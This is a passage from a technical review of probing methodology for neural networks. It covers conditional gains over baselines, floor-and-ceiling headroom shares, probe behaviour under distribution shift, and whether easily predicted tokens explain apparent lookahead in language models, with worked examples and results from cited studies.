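If the combined probe gets every case that either input can settle, it gets 35 + 25 + 20 = 80 right. The representation adds 20 correct answers to the baseline's. Subtraction counts those 20 but takes off the 25 that only the baseline gets right, which gives −5. This penalises the representation for not duplicating information that was already available. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a representation could encode only the parts of speech that the word itself doesn't determine. Such a representation would do much worse than word vectors in a separate comparison, although it would contain exactly the information the researcher was looking for.

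The gap between the two measures is the score with both inputs minus the score with the representation alone, here 80 − 55 = 25 points. For well-trained probes, this gap can't be negative, because an extra input never lowers the best achievable score. The separate difference is therefore a lower limit on the conditional gain. A positive difference shows that the representation adds something, but it may add something even when the difference is negative. Pimentel and colleagues trained separate probes on BERT and fastText, so in the Turkish and Tamil results above, BERT may still have contained usable information that fastText lacked.

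Researchers still compare a representation's score with a separate baseline score. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) probed the open language model Qwen3.8 27B for how strongly a reader stresses each word of an audiobook. With three levels of stress, a linear probe scored 66.7% on a contextual layer and 62.9% on the embedding layer, which encodes each word without context. This difference supports their conclusion that the contextual layer contains more than word identity, but the gain from adding the contextual layer to the embedding layer could be larger than 3.8 points.

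When activations score below a baseline, sometimes they really do add nothing to it. Garg probed Othello-GPT, a small network trained on moves from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The baseline recorded where discs had been placed but ignored the flips. When the target was whether each square was black, white or empty, linear probes scored 0.768 on the baseline, 0.745 on the activations and 0.767 on the two combined, so the activations added nothing. When the target was instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, the scores were 0.808, 0.986 and 0.989, a conditional gain of 0.18.

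A representation can have a positive conditional gain even if it doesn't predict the target by itself. *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) divides conditional mutual information into unique information, which only one input provides, and synergistic information, which exists only in the combination. Suppose the baseline contains the sum of the target and random noise, and the representation contains only that noise. The representation alone carries no information about the target, but a linear probe with both inputs can subtract the noise and predict the target perfectly. Some or all of the 20 points in the example above could come from synergistic information, so the representation's score alone is worth reporting alongside the gain.

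### Parts of speech in the deeper layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues tested their method on ELMo, which has two contextual layers, and RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with twelve. The baseline was each model's embedding layer, and all probes were linear. The probes predicted five properties of English text: coarse part of speech (17 tags), finer-grained part of speech, grammatical relations, named entities such as people and companies, and sentence sentiment. The table gives the results for ELMo in bits.

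| ELMo | Separate scores: layer 1 / layer 2 | Conditional gain: layer 1 / layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Fine part of speech | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

This addresses the question Hewitt and Liang left open of which of the two layers represents parts of speech better. Giving the probe word identity at both layers removes any advantage layer 1 gets from making word identity easier to extract. For coarse parts of speech, this halves layer 1's lead from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Part of the lead came from word identity, as they suspected, but layer 1 stays ahead, so this result does not support the reversed ranking by selectivity.

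The effect is easier to see in RoBERTa because it has more layers. This table shows the gains at a middle layer where the probes did well and at the last layer. Each gain is the difference between two cross-entropies that Hewitt and colleagues report.

| RoBERTa | Layers | Separate scores (bits) | Conditional gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | 4 / 12 | 0.219 / 0.175 | 0.226 / 0.219 |
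| Fine part of speech | 4 / 12 | 0.212 / 0.162 | 0.219 / 0.213 |
| Grammatical relation | 4 / 12 | 0.841 / 0.722 | 0.873 / 0.784 |
| Named entities | 4 / 12 | 0.224 / 0.200 | 0.227 / 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 7 / 12 | 0.181 / 0.060 | 0.188 / 0.076 |

Separate scores show RoBERTa losing about a fifth of its information about coarse parts of speech between layers 4 and 12, but the conditional gain falls by only 3%. The later layers mostly lose information that the word itself already provides, while the contribution of context remains. For named entities and sentiment, the decline is nearly the same with either method. Conditioning made the most difference for part of speech, the target that the word predicts best.

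The estimates have errors of roughly 0.01 bits. For instance, ELMo's conditional gain for sentiment at layer 1 is slightly below the separate difference, which could not happen with ideal probes. The remaining drop of 0.007 bits for coarse parts of speech is too small to interpret, but it is clearly smaller than 0.044, and the finer tags show the same pattern. Most of this would not be visible in accuracy, since the embedding layer alone gets 90.8% of the coarse tags right, and layers 4 and 12 get 97.6% and 96.9%.

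### The gain depends on the baseline

A conditional gain over word vectors includes whatever context contributes, however simple. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM helped to predict parts of speech, and a list of the neighbouring words would too. A positive gain over word identity therefore shows that the representation contains usable context, but not that training put it there. Testing that would require a baseline that includes the neighbouring words or an untrained network's activations.

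Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much the choice matters. They predicted whether an answer was wrong, using two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their baseline combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. They trained one predictor on each kind and another to combine the predictors' scores, then added the score of a probe on the hidden states.

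On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding hidden states to the baseline raised Llama's AUROC by 0.060 when the baseline's only text was the option Llama selected. Llama usually explained its choices, and adding its full response to the baseline cut the gain to 0.039, so about a third of the hidden states' apparent contribution was already available in the written answer. The AUROC with everything combined barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.808. Qwen usually gave only a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

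A weak baseline can make a representation look better. When Li, Ma and Wang removed the generation signals from the baseline, the gain rose for both models while the final predictions got worse. To guard against this, they checked that the combined baseline was at most 0.02 worse than any of its parts. The gain also depends on the type of probe. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, it was 0.029 with logistic regression but only 0.0045 with an MLP, which was indistinguishable from zero.

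Defenders of the method can fairly reply that the gain is meant to depend on the baseline. A developer deciding whether a monitor should read activations wants to know what they add to the information already available, so the baseline should be exactly that information. A gain therefore means little unless the researcher states the baseline and shows that its predictor is good.

### Gains on different data are hard to compare

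The gain can't exceed what the baseline leaves unpredicted. Li, Ma and Wang also asked the models to recall the catalogue numbers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and labelled an answer wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The number itself was a strong clue to the label, so the baseline was already close to perfect.

| AUROC | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Conditional gain |
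|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Qwen's hidden states alone scored much higher on recall than on multiple choice, but their conditional gain on recall was 18 times smaller, based on unrounded figures. They closed a similar share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score on both tasks: about 14% of a 0.011 gap on recall and about 16% of a 0.180 gap on multiple choice. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that they were 18 times less informative beyond the baseline on recall. A better way of extracting the recall signal raised the score of the hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the conditional gain reached only 0.004.

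The same problem affects comparisons between targets. At RoBERTa's layer 4, the conditional gain is 0.873 bits for grammatical relations and 0.226 bits for coarse parts of speech. But word vectors leave 1.466 bits of uncertainty about the relation and only 0.335 about the part of speech. The representation therefore removes a larger share of the remaining uncertainty for parts of speech than for relations, roughly 67% against 60%.

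These percentages apply only if perfect prediction is possible. If part of the target cannot be predicted from the network's full input, the largest possible gain is smaller still, and it can change with the data even if the network represents the available information equally well. The conditional gain halved for this reason in one of Garg's experiments.

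## Scoring a probe against both a floor and a ceiling

A conditional gain is hard to judge without knowing how large it could have been. Garg provides this upper limit by measuring each probe score against a ceiling as well as a floor. The headroom is the distance between the floor and the ceiling, and the headroom share is the fraction of that distance the probe covers.

### The formulas

The researcher first specifies a target and two sets of information, ideally before looking at any probe scores. The target *T* is the quantity the probe predicts. The restricted information *O* is the set of simple inputs whose predictive power shouldn't be credited to the network. The full information *I* is everything the network receives, which includes *O* and additional evidence *X*.

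Var(T | O) is the variance left in the target for someone who knows *O*, and E[ ] averages it over the data. Garg's definitions are:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

headroom = ceiling − floor

headroom share = (R² of the probe − floor) / headroom

The floor is the R² of the best possible predictor that uses only *O*, and the ceiling is the R² of the best possible predictor that uses *I*. When the targets are labels, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². The last formula has the same form as the chance-corrected score, with the floor in place of the blind guess and the ceiling in place of 1.

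No probe can have an expected score above the ceiling. The activations are a function of the input, so the probe's prediction is too. For any given input, the target still varies around its mean with variance Var(T | I), and a prediction that misses this mean by *d* has an expected squared error of Var(T | I) + *d*². Averaging over inputs gives a mean squared error of at least E[Var(T | I)], and hence an R² no higher than the ceiling. The argument holds for any type of probe and for untrained networks, but it fails when the representation depends on something outside *I*. Garg also applies the method to recordings from an animal's somatosensory cortex, where neurons may carry information that the experimenters never measured, so the ceiling there is only a point of reference.

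A probe can score below the floor, so the floor is not a limit in the way the ceiling is. Suppose *O* is a number with variance 1, *Z* is a hidden coin flip worth +1 or −1, and the target is T = O + Z. The network receives *O* and a report of the coin flip that is right 90% of the time. *O* accounts for half the target's variance, so the floor is 0.50. Given the report, the best guess at *Z* is +0.8 or −0.8, which explains 0.64 of its variance. The ceiling is therefore (1 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.82, and the headroom is 0.32. A probe with an R² of 0.66 covers half of the headroom.

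Now suppose the representation keeps the report and discards *O*. A probe on it reaches an R² of only 0.32, so the headroom share is (0.32 − 0.50) / 0.32 = −0.56, even though the representation contains all the information the input gives about the coin. Conditional probing solves this problem, as does a conditional version of the share that Garg defines. The conditional share uses the R² of a probe given both *O* and the representation, which raises the share to 1 in this example. With ideal predictors, the ordinary share never exceeds the conditional one, just as the difference between separate scores never exceeds the conditional gain.

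### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Headroom times the target's variance equals the average variance, given *O*, of E[T | I] − E[T | O]. This difference is how far the additional evidence moves the best prediction. If the evidence stops moving the prediction, headroom is zero. Garg shows that this can happen for two reasons, both involving a hidden variable *Z* that the network has to infer from *X*, where the target is T = f(O, Z).

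Under weak target sensitivity, the target barely depends on *Z*. If a change of one unit in *Z* changes the target by at most L(O), then

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

When a target is too easy, knowing *Z* exactly would hardly help, and the floor rises towards the ceiling. Part of speech is a mild example.

Under weak identification, the target may depend strongly on *Z*, but the evidence doesn't reveal *Z*. If *Z* can move the target by at most *M* in total, then

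headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

where MI is the conditional mutual information between the evidence and the hidden variable, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The ceiling falls towards the floor. This happens to targets that the available information can't pin down.

Changing one number at a time in the coin example produces both:

| Target | Report correct | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
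|---|---|---|---|---|
| O + Z | 90% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| O + 0.1 Z | 90% | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.006 |
| O + Z | 55% | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

The sensitivity bound for the middle row is 0.0099, and the identification bound for the last row is 0.0050, almost exactly the true value. *O* alone provides an R² of 0.99 on the middle target and 0.50 on the last, so a probe with those scores does no better than *O*, even though the first score looks excellent and the second mediocre. No probe on either target could show much about whether the network had computed the coin's value.

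In real data, the quality of the evidence and the sensitivity of the target often change at the same time. Garg varied them separately in a simulation of gene-activity measurements and found that headroom stayed large only when both were high.

### A network that has to infer hidden variation

Garg's main experiment uses a task simple enough that reference points can be computed exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of the same effect. Each simulated meta-analysis has 32 studies of one true effect μ, which is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A study's reported effect *x*ᵢ differs from μ partly because of sampling noise, whose variance σᵢ² the study reports, and partly because the effect really varies between studies. The variance of these real differences, τ², is the same for all 32 studies. A transformer receives *x*ᵢ and log σᵢ² for each study, but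 never τ², and must predict μ.

The right weight for a study is *w*ᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²). If τ² is zero, a study with a sampling variance of 0.1 deserves ten times the weight of a study with a variance of 1. If τ² is 0.5, it deserves only 2.5 times the weight. To weight the studies well, the network needs some estimate of τ², and the only evidence is how widely the reported effects scatter. Given τ², two sums contain everything relevant to μ:

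S₁ = Σ wᵢ

S₂ = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

The best prediction is then S₂ / (S₁ + 1), with an expected squared error of 1 / (S₁ + 1). Garg calls this predictor an oracle because it uses the true τ².

Garg trained transformers of five sizes, from 3,345 to 793,601 parameters, five times each. The probes predict log S₁ and τ² from the last layer, after the network has read all 32 studies. *O* is the list of sampling variances and *X* is the list of reported effects, so the headroom measures how much the scatter of the effects can reveal about the target. Garg computed the exact floor by averaging the target over all possible values of τ², and the exact ceiling by weighting those values in the average by how well each fits the reported effects.

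The trained networks then received noisier studies. The range of τ² tripled, from 0–0.5 to 0–1.5, but the sampling variances grew even more, and the median share of a study's total variance that comes from sampling noise rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The results for the largest network are:

| Target and data | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | Probe R² | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log S₁, original | 0.012 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
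| log S₁, shifted | 0.092 | 0.466 | 0.374 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| τ², original | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| τ², shifted | 0.000 | 0.404 | 0.404 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

For log S₁, the share is (0.64 − 0.012) / 0.809 = 0.78 on the original data and (0.40 − 0.092) / 0.374 = 0.82 on the shifted data. The raw score drops by more than a third, but the share stays about the same, since its small rise is within the variation between training runs.

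The ceiling fell by 0.36 while the floor rose by only 0.08, so weak identification accounts for most of the lost headroom. The sampling variances could in theory have made the target easy instead. When sampling noise dominates completely, τ² hardly affects the weights, and *O* alone predicts log S₁ almost perfectly. A probe's R² could then rise even as the evidence about τ² disappeared. Each study's information about τ² is proportional to 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)². The average total variance rose about sevenfold, from 0.41 to 2.87, which cuts that information very roughly by a factor of 50. The wider range of τ² made its values easier to tell apart, but not by enough to compensate.

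With linear probes throughout, adding the network's activations to the sampling variances raised the R² for log S₁ by 0.58 on the original data and by 0.31 on the shifted data. The headroom available to a linear predictor also fell by about half, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the conditional share, which is the gain divided by the headroom, was 0.95 in both cases. The smaller conditional gain on the shifted data is therefore not evidence that the representation became less informative.

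This share is 0.95 instead of 0.78 largely because of the linear ceiling. A linear predictor given summaries of the full input reached an R² of only 0.63 on the original data, compared with the exact ceiling of 0.82. The network therefore appears to have extracted nearly everything when measured against the linear ceiling, although it missed about a fifth by the exact one. A probe can also exceed a linear ceiling, because a linear probe can do better on the activations than on the input, as it did with Jiang's parity networks.

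### Did the representation degrade?

Garg concludes that the shifted data had lost information and that the representation had not become less informative. The shares behind this conclusion come from the largest network. Applying the same formula to the probe scores that Garg reports for the smaller ones gives a less tidy picture:

| Parameters | log S₁ share, original / shifted | τ² share, original / shifted | Squared error relative to oracle, shifted |
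|---|---|---|---|
| 25,537 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 2.4 |
| 100,225 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.69 | 2.6 |
| 200,193 | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 2.2 |
| 793,601 | 0.78 / 0.82 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 2.1 |

Only the largest network keeps its share on both targets. Variation between runs could explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.69, but not the fall from 0.73 to 0.53. So the smaller networks seem to lose some information that is still in their input, and to lose less of it as their size increases. All of these networks are tiny compared with language models, and a steady share at one size is weak evidence that even larger networks would behave the same way.

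Garg leaves out the smallest network, with 3,345 parameters, because it didn't reliably learn to represent either target. Under the shift, this network's average share for log S₁ rises from 0.33 to 0.56 while its prediction error grows 28-fold. Its original scores varied a lot between runs, but these results show that a stable or rising share doesn't guarantee that a network predicts well.

The errors of the other four networks are harder to explain if their representations are intact. Their squared error at predicting μ rose by a factor of 12 to 15. It was within 3% of the oracle's on the original data and 2.1 to 2.6 times the oracle's on the shifted data, so the oracle's error must have risen about sixfold. Noisier data therefore accounts for a factor of about six, and the networks' worse performance relative to the oracle accounts for the remaining factor of two or more.

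Part of that second factor could be unavoidable, since the oracle knows τ² and the networks don't. Garg did not compute the lowest error possible without τ², but a plain average of the 32 reported effects gives an upper bound on it, because it weights every study equally and doesn't use τ². Under the distributions Garg used for the shifted data, the plain average's expected squared error is the average total variance divided by the number of studies, or (2.12 + 0.75) / 32 = 0.090. The oracle's error under the same distributions is about 0.066. The plain average's error is therefore about 1.35 times the oracle's, while the networks' error averages 2.1 to 2.6 times the oracle's. Missing information about τ² can't explain all of that extra error, so some of it comes from the networks themselves failing on the shifted data.

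The probes can't locate the fault because a good prediction of μ needs both S₁ and S₂, and Garg probed log S₁ and τ² but not S₂. The network might have computed the total weight, S₁, accurately but the sum of the weighted effects, S₂, badly, in which case part of the representation did degrade. Alternatively, the last layer might contain everything the prediction needs, but in a form that the network's fixed output weights no longer decode correctly.

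Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) found a case of the second kind in *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* They trained transformers to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new question. Some had a bottleneck that forced them to summarise the examples in a short vector before using the question. When the questions in regression tasks came from a range three times as wide as in training, every network did much worse. Yet for most tasks, a linear probe could decode the rule's parameters from the vector with high accuracy, and replacing the network's learned final stage with the correct formula largely solved the problem. So a network can hold the right information and fail to use it. But the shift here affected only the questions, so summarising the examples was no harder than in training. Garg's shift changes the studies themselves,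 which makes the earlier step harder as well.

In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) report faults of both kinds. Their transformers fitted straight lines to noiseless examples with a mean squared error of 0.000009 on familiar data. Tripling the range of the coefficients raised the error to 0.62, although ordinary least squares remained exact. Normalisation just before the output limits the size of predictions, which is a fault in the readout. Attention also settles on a few of the examples, which leaves the network with less of the evidence it needs. Networks trained without the final normalisation still failed under the shift. The limit on prediction size is unlikely to explain Garg's results, because μ has the same distribution before and after the shift and the network never needs larger outputs. The attention fault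 could plausibly apply to a sum over 32 studies.

The meaning of a probe's score on shifted data depends on whether the researcher refits the probe. Garg's linear probes come within about 0.02 of the linear ceiling there for both targets. Probes fitted on the original data could hardly do that, so Garg almost certainly refitted them. A refitted probe measures whether the information is still present in some linear form. The network's output weights don't change after training, so the network can use the information only if it keeps its original form.

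In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model's answers were right. Their measure resembles the headroom share, with 0 for a random ranking of the answers and 1 for a perfect one. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training data matched the test data and 0.32 when its training data came from a single dataset for a different task. The test data were the same, so neither reference point changed and the whole drop was in the probe's performance. Linear probes trained and tested within each kind of data still worked. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information is still present but its relation to the activations changes.

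A network's own later layers may be even more fragile than a transferred probe. *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (2026) derives upper limits on how much each can lose when a multimodal language model processes non-text representations. It estimates that the model's decoder is about 30 times as sensitive to this shift as a linear probe. The limits allow a larger loss in the decoder but don't prove one. They are consistent with a pattern in which a probe can read information that the model can't use.

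Refitting also gives different results at different layers. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) refitted linear classifiers to frozen image networks using shifted data. On coloured digits, where colour was a misleading clue, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points. For a vision transformer the difference was only 1.1 points. Information missing from the last layer can therefore still be present in earlier ones. Garg's shares describe the last layer, which matters most for the output, but they don't show what the smaller networks lost before that layer or where they lost it.

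The part of Garg's claim that holds up is narrower than "the representation did not degrade". In the largest network, a refitted probe could still extract about the same share of the available information about τ² and log S₁, so the fall in raw R² from 0.64 to 0.40 is not evidence of damage. The representation of S₂ may still have degraded, and the prediction error is good evidence that some part of the network did.

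### Choosing the floor

A headroom share depends on the choice of *O*, *I* and *T*, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion. In the meta-analysis experiment, the floor includes only the sampling variances. The DerSimonian–Laird estimator is a standard formula for estimating τ² from the scatter of the effects. A linear predictor given this estimate and other input summaries reached an R² of 0.63 for log S₁, while the linear probe on the activations reached 0.60. If a researcher counted those summaries as simple inputs, the floor would rise to 0.63, and the probe would give no evidence that the network had gone beyond them. Garg asks whether the network infers τ² at all, so the lower floor is the right one for that question. A researcher asking whether the network outperforms textbook statistics would need the higher floor.

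Often there is no obvious place to draw the line. Garg's remedy is to use a series of nested floors:

1. Fix the target and the full information, and estimate one ceiling.
2. List several sets of simple inputs, each containing the one before it.
3. Estimate a floor from each set.
4. Report the probe's headroom share above every floor.

With ideal predictors, adding inputs can't lower the floor or increase the headroom. If the share drops sharply at some step, the inputs added at that step account for the probe's apparent success.

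Garg tried this on TabPFN, a model for data in tables, after fine-tuning it to predict the gap between two electron energy levels in molecules. The probes predicted each level separately. The first floor used only the molecule's chemical composition and electric charge. Later floors added the molecule's rough shape, then its overall separation of charge, and finally properties such as polarisability and heat capacity. The full information also included detailed distances between atoms.

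| Energy level | First floor | Last floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share above first / last floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest occupied | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Lowest unoccupied | 0.458 | 0.504 | 0.693 | 0.660 | 0.86 / 0.82 |

The shares are stable, and the simple descriptions account for most of each raw score. But the stability was almost guaranteed, because the extra inputs barely raised the floors. A series of floors is a severe test only if some step adds inputs that predict the target well. One of Garg's other series, for a linear probe on Othello-GPT, had such a step. The share of headroom was positive above the two simpler floors and negative above the third, whose inputs included who had placed each disc.

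On real data, researchers also have to estimate the floor by training a predictor on *O*, and a badly trained predictor makes it too low. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how often this produces a false gain. They studied vision transformers whose internal "routing" signals, such as the weights that control which parts of the network contribute, seem to help predict whether the network's answer is correct. They kept the real signals but redrew the correct/incorrect labels at random, with probabilities that depended only on the network's stated confidence, so routing couldn't add any information beyond confidence. A small neural network probe still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 comparisons, while a linear probe showed none.

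The cause was a default software setting that kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, although the comparison used the quality of the predicted probabilities. In a test where every probe trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, this rule selected the confidence-only probe's version from epoch 18 on average. Selecting by the quality of the probabilities would have chosen the version from epoch 56. Routing appeared to contribute mostly because this baseline was undertrained, and random noise in place of routing produced the same effect. Changing the selection rule removed all 528 false gains in the full set of 1,920 comparisons, but the corrected comparison was still insensitive. When Liang and colleagues planted a weak but real routing signal of about 0.005 nats in two test settings, it failed to detect the signal in all 40 attempts. A test that compared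 the real routing signals with plausible substitutes, drawn to match each case's outputs, detected it in 21.

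## Do easily predicted tokens account for apparent lookahead?

A language model writes one token at a time, but a probe on its activations at one position can often predict tokens several positions later. Some researchers take this as evidence of planning. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations at the end of a prompt to predict features of the whole response, such as its length or which animal would appear in a story. They treat any non-trivial success as a sign that the model has planned its response. The opposing view is that a probe can succeed even if the model has planned nothing, because much of any text consists of frequent words and fixed phrases that are easy to guess.

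### How the mix of tokens changes a score

Divide the tokens of a text into easy ones, which simple statistics already predict well, and the rest. If a share *s* of the tokens is easy, then

accuracy = *s* × (accuracy on easy tokens) + (1 − *s*) × (accuracy on the rest)

If a probe gets 95% of easy tokens right and 10% of the others, it scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44 on text with 40% easy tokens, and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.61 on text with 60%. The score rises by 17 percentage points although the representation is the same.

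The mix of easy and hard tokens can also reverse a comparison between probes. A second probe that gets 90% of easy tokens and 5% of the others right is worse than the first probe on both, but it scores 0.56 on the text with more easy tokens, while the first probe scores 0.44 on the other text. Lookahead studies have this problem whenever they compare different kinds of text, or different models that each write their own continuations.

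One remedy is to compare the probe with a frequency baseline, which ignores the context and always predicts the most common tokens. This baseline can score well when several guesses are allowed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten most frequent tokens make up 23 to 25% of English Wikipedia, so guessing those ten every time would include the right answer about a quarter of the time. A previous-word baseline, or bigram model, predicts whatever most often follows a given word, so it also accounts for common phrases such as "New York".

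Subtracting a baseline removes most but not all of the effect of the mix of easy and harder tokens. If the baseline predicts 95% of easy tokens correctly and none of the others, the first probe beats it by 6 percentage points on one text and 4 on the other, because only the harder tokens contribute to the gain. The headroom share varies less between the texts, at 0.097 and 0.093, assuming every token is perfectly predictable.

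Researchers can also report accuracy separately for each class of token. On both texts, the first probe then scores 95% on easy tokens and 10% on the others. Excluding easy tokens leaves only the 10%. Reweighting keeps both classes but fixes their shares. With half the weight on each, the first probe scores 52.5% and the second 47.5% on either text, so the better probe is ahead again. All of these methods need a definition of "easy" that doesn't depend on the probe's results.

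### Future Lens and the token after next

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked how much the activations at a single position of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, reveal about tokens beyond the next one. The targets were the tokens that GPT-J itself went on to write. They compared four methods:

- A linear model predicts the later token directly from the activations.
- A linear model predicts the final-layer activations at the later position, and GPT-J's own output layer turns them into a token.
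- The researchers transplant the activations into a generic prompt, such as a request to hear more about something, and GPT-J continues from there.
- They do the same with a prompt of ten trained vectors in place of words.

The trained prompt did best, predicting the token after next from middle-layer activations with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline built from 900,000 documents.

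This comparison overstates what the activations contain, because the transplant methods also feed GPT-J the tokens in between. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the token after next is "York", and the transplanted run receives "New" before predicting "York". Given "New", GPT-J is a far stronger predictor than a table of word pairs, regardless of what the transplanted activations contribute. The results at longer distances fit this explanation. Four tokens ahead, the trained prompt receives three of the actual tokens, and its accuracy was still 46.9%. The linear models receive only the activations, and their accuracy had fallen to about 15%.

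The linear models are the most similar to an ordinary probe of the methods here. Pal and colleagues report these models' accuracy at layer 14 separately for short and long context tokens, and combining the two gives about 25% for the token after next, only about five points above the bigram baseline. This margin may understate the information in the activations if the baseline sees the token just before the target, as bigram models normally do, because the linear models don't see that token.

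Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. For the token after next, the trained prompt's accuracy rose with GPT-J's confidence in its next-token prediction:

| GPT-J's confidence | Accuracy of the trained prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

If these four groups made up 50, 25, 15 and 10% of a test set, overall accuracy would be 48%. With the shares reversed, it would be 78%. Pal and colleagues reasonably suggest trusting the method more when the model is confident, but the table also shows that overall accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing each group's share. Their own sample favoured easy text, because they included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

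The paper's breakdown by token type classifies the last token of the context, not the token to be predicted, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from frequent targets. The results for names are more informative. If fixed phrases explained the overall results, multi-token names should be unusually easy to predict, but accuracy on them was 44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead, similar to the overall figures or slightly lower. Fixed names, at least, don't account for most of the score.

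### Longer distances in ordinary text

Ma and Rui compared probes at longer distances with a frequency baseline. They had the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models in their study continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large text dataset, always taking the most likely token. They trained linear probes on 1,000 passages and tested them on the other 200, counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was indistinguishable from the frequency baseline at every layer of all three models.

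Ma and Rui conclude that lookahead over this distance isn't a general property of activations. The result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because the probes had little training data for their size. A linear probe from Llama-3.1-70B's 8,192 activations to its 128,256 possible tokens has over a billion weights. The test passages contained about 21,000 tokens, so the training passages probably contained around 105,000. Many rare tokens appear only once or twice in a training set of that size, and others don't appear at all.

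In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) probed a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. A third of the test tokens had never occurred as labels in the probe's training data. At the last step, the probe's accuracy on the exact token was 15.5% overall, but 23.4% on tokens it had seen as labels and practically zero on the rest. Some of the accuracy gap between frequent and rare tokens therefore comes from the probe's training data, and would appear even if the network represented both equally well.

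In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) got inconclusive results from lookahead probes in a more controlled setting. They trained a language model on strings from an artificial grammar and gave small neural network probes the activations from all layers and all positions so far. The probes clearly beat guessing only for the next token. For later tokens, accuracy hardly changed with distance. Probes that predicted future activations instead of tokens had similar errors at every distance.

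They attribute this partly to how a target's own variability affects a probe's error. In a slightly adapted version of their example, *X* is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and another equals *X* half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe on *X* predicts the first target perfectly and makes large errors on the second, although *X* carries no information about the first and 1.66 bits about the second. This is a good argument against comparing raw errors, but comparing each probe with a baseline that gets no input fixes the problem. Always guessing 0 is also perfect on the first target, so the probe gains nothing there. On the second, the best linear probe improves on the best constant guess, with an R² of 0.18.

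Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed the activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between earlier and later codes. On the grammar, the mutual information fell quickly as the distance between codes grew. On path-finding problems, which require the model to find a route through a network, the activations contained information about later steps before the model began its answer. Mutual information already accounts for frequency because it measures only the reduction in uncertainty, but it still includes anything about later codes that is predictable from the preceding text.

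Tokens can become easier to predict from the preceding text as a sequence gets longer. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) predicted future tokens from activations while models generated a series of random samples. The R² dropped sharply with distance, but as samples accumulated in the context it rose to nearly 0.8 for a Llama model and almost 1.0 for a Qwen model. The paper attributes the rise to stronger planning as the model settles on a plan. R² would also rise if the sequence became more regular, making later samples predictable from earlier ones. Predicting each token from the earlier samples alone would show how much of the rise this explains.

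### Function words and depth

Easy tokens also distort comparisons between layers. Gupta and colleagues traced next-token predictions through four open models with a tuned lens, a trained linear map that converts each layer's activations into input for the model's output layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions.

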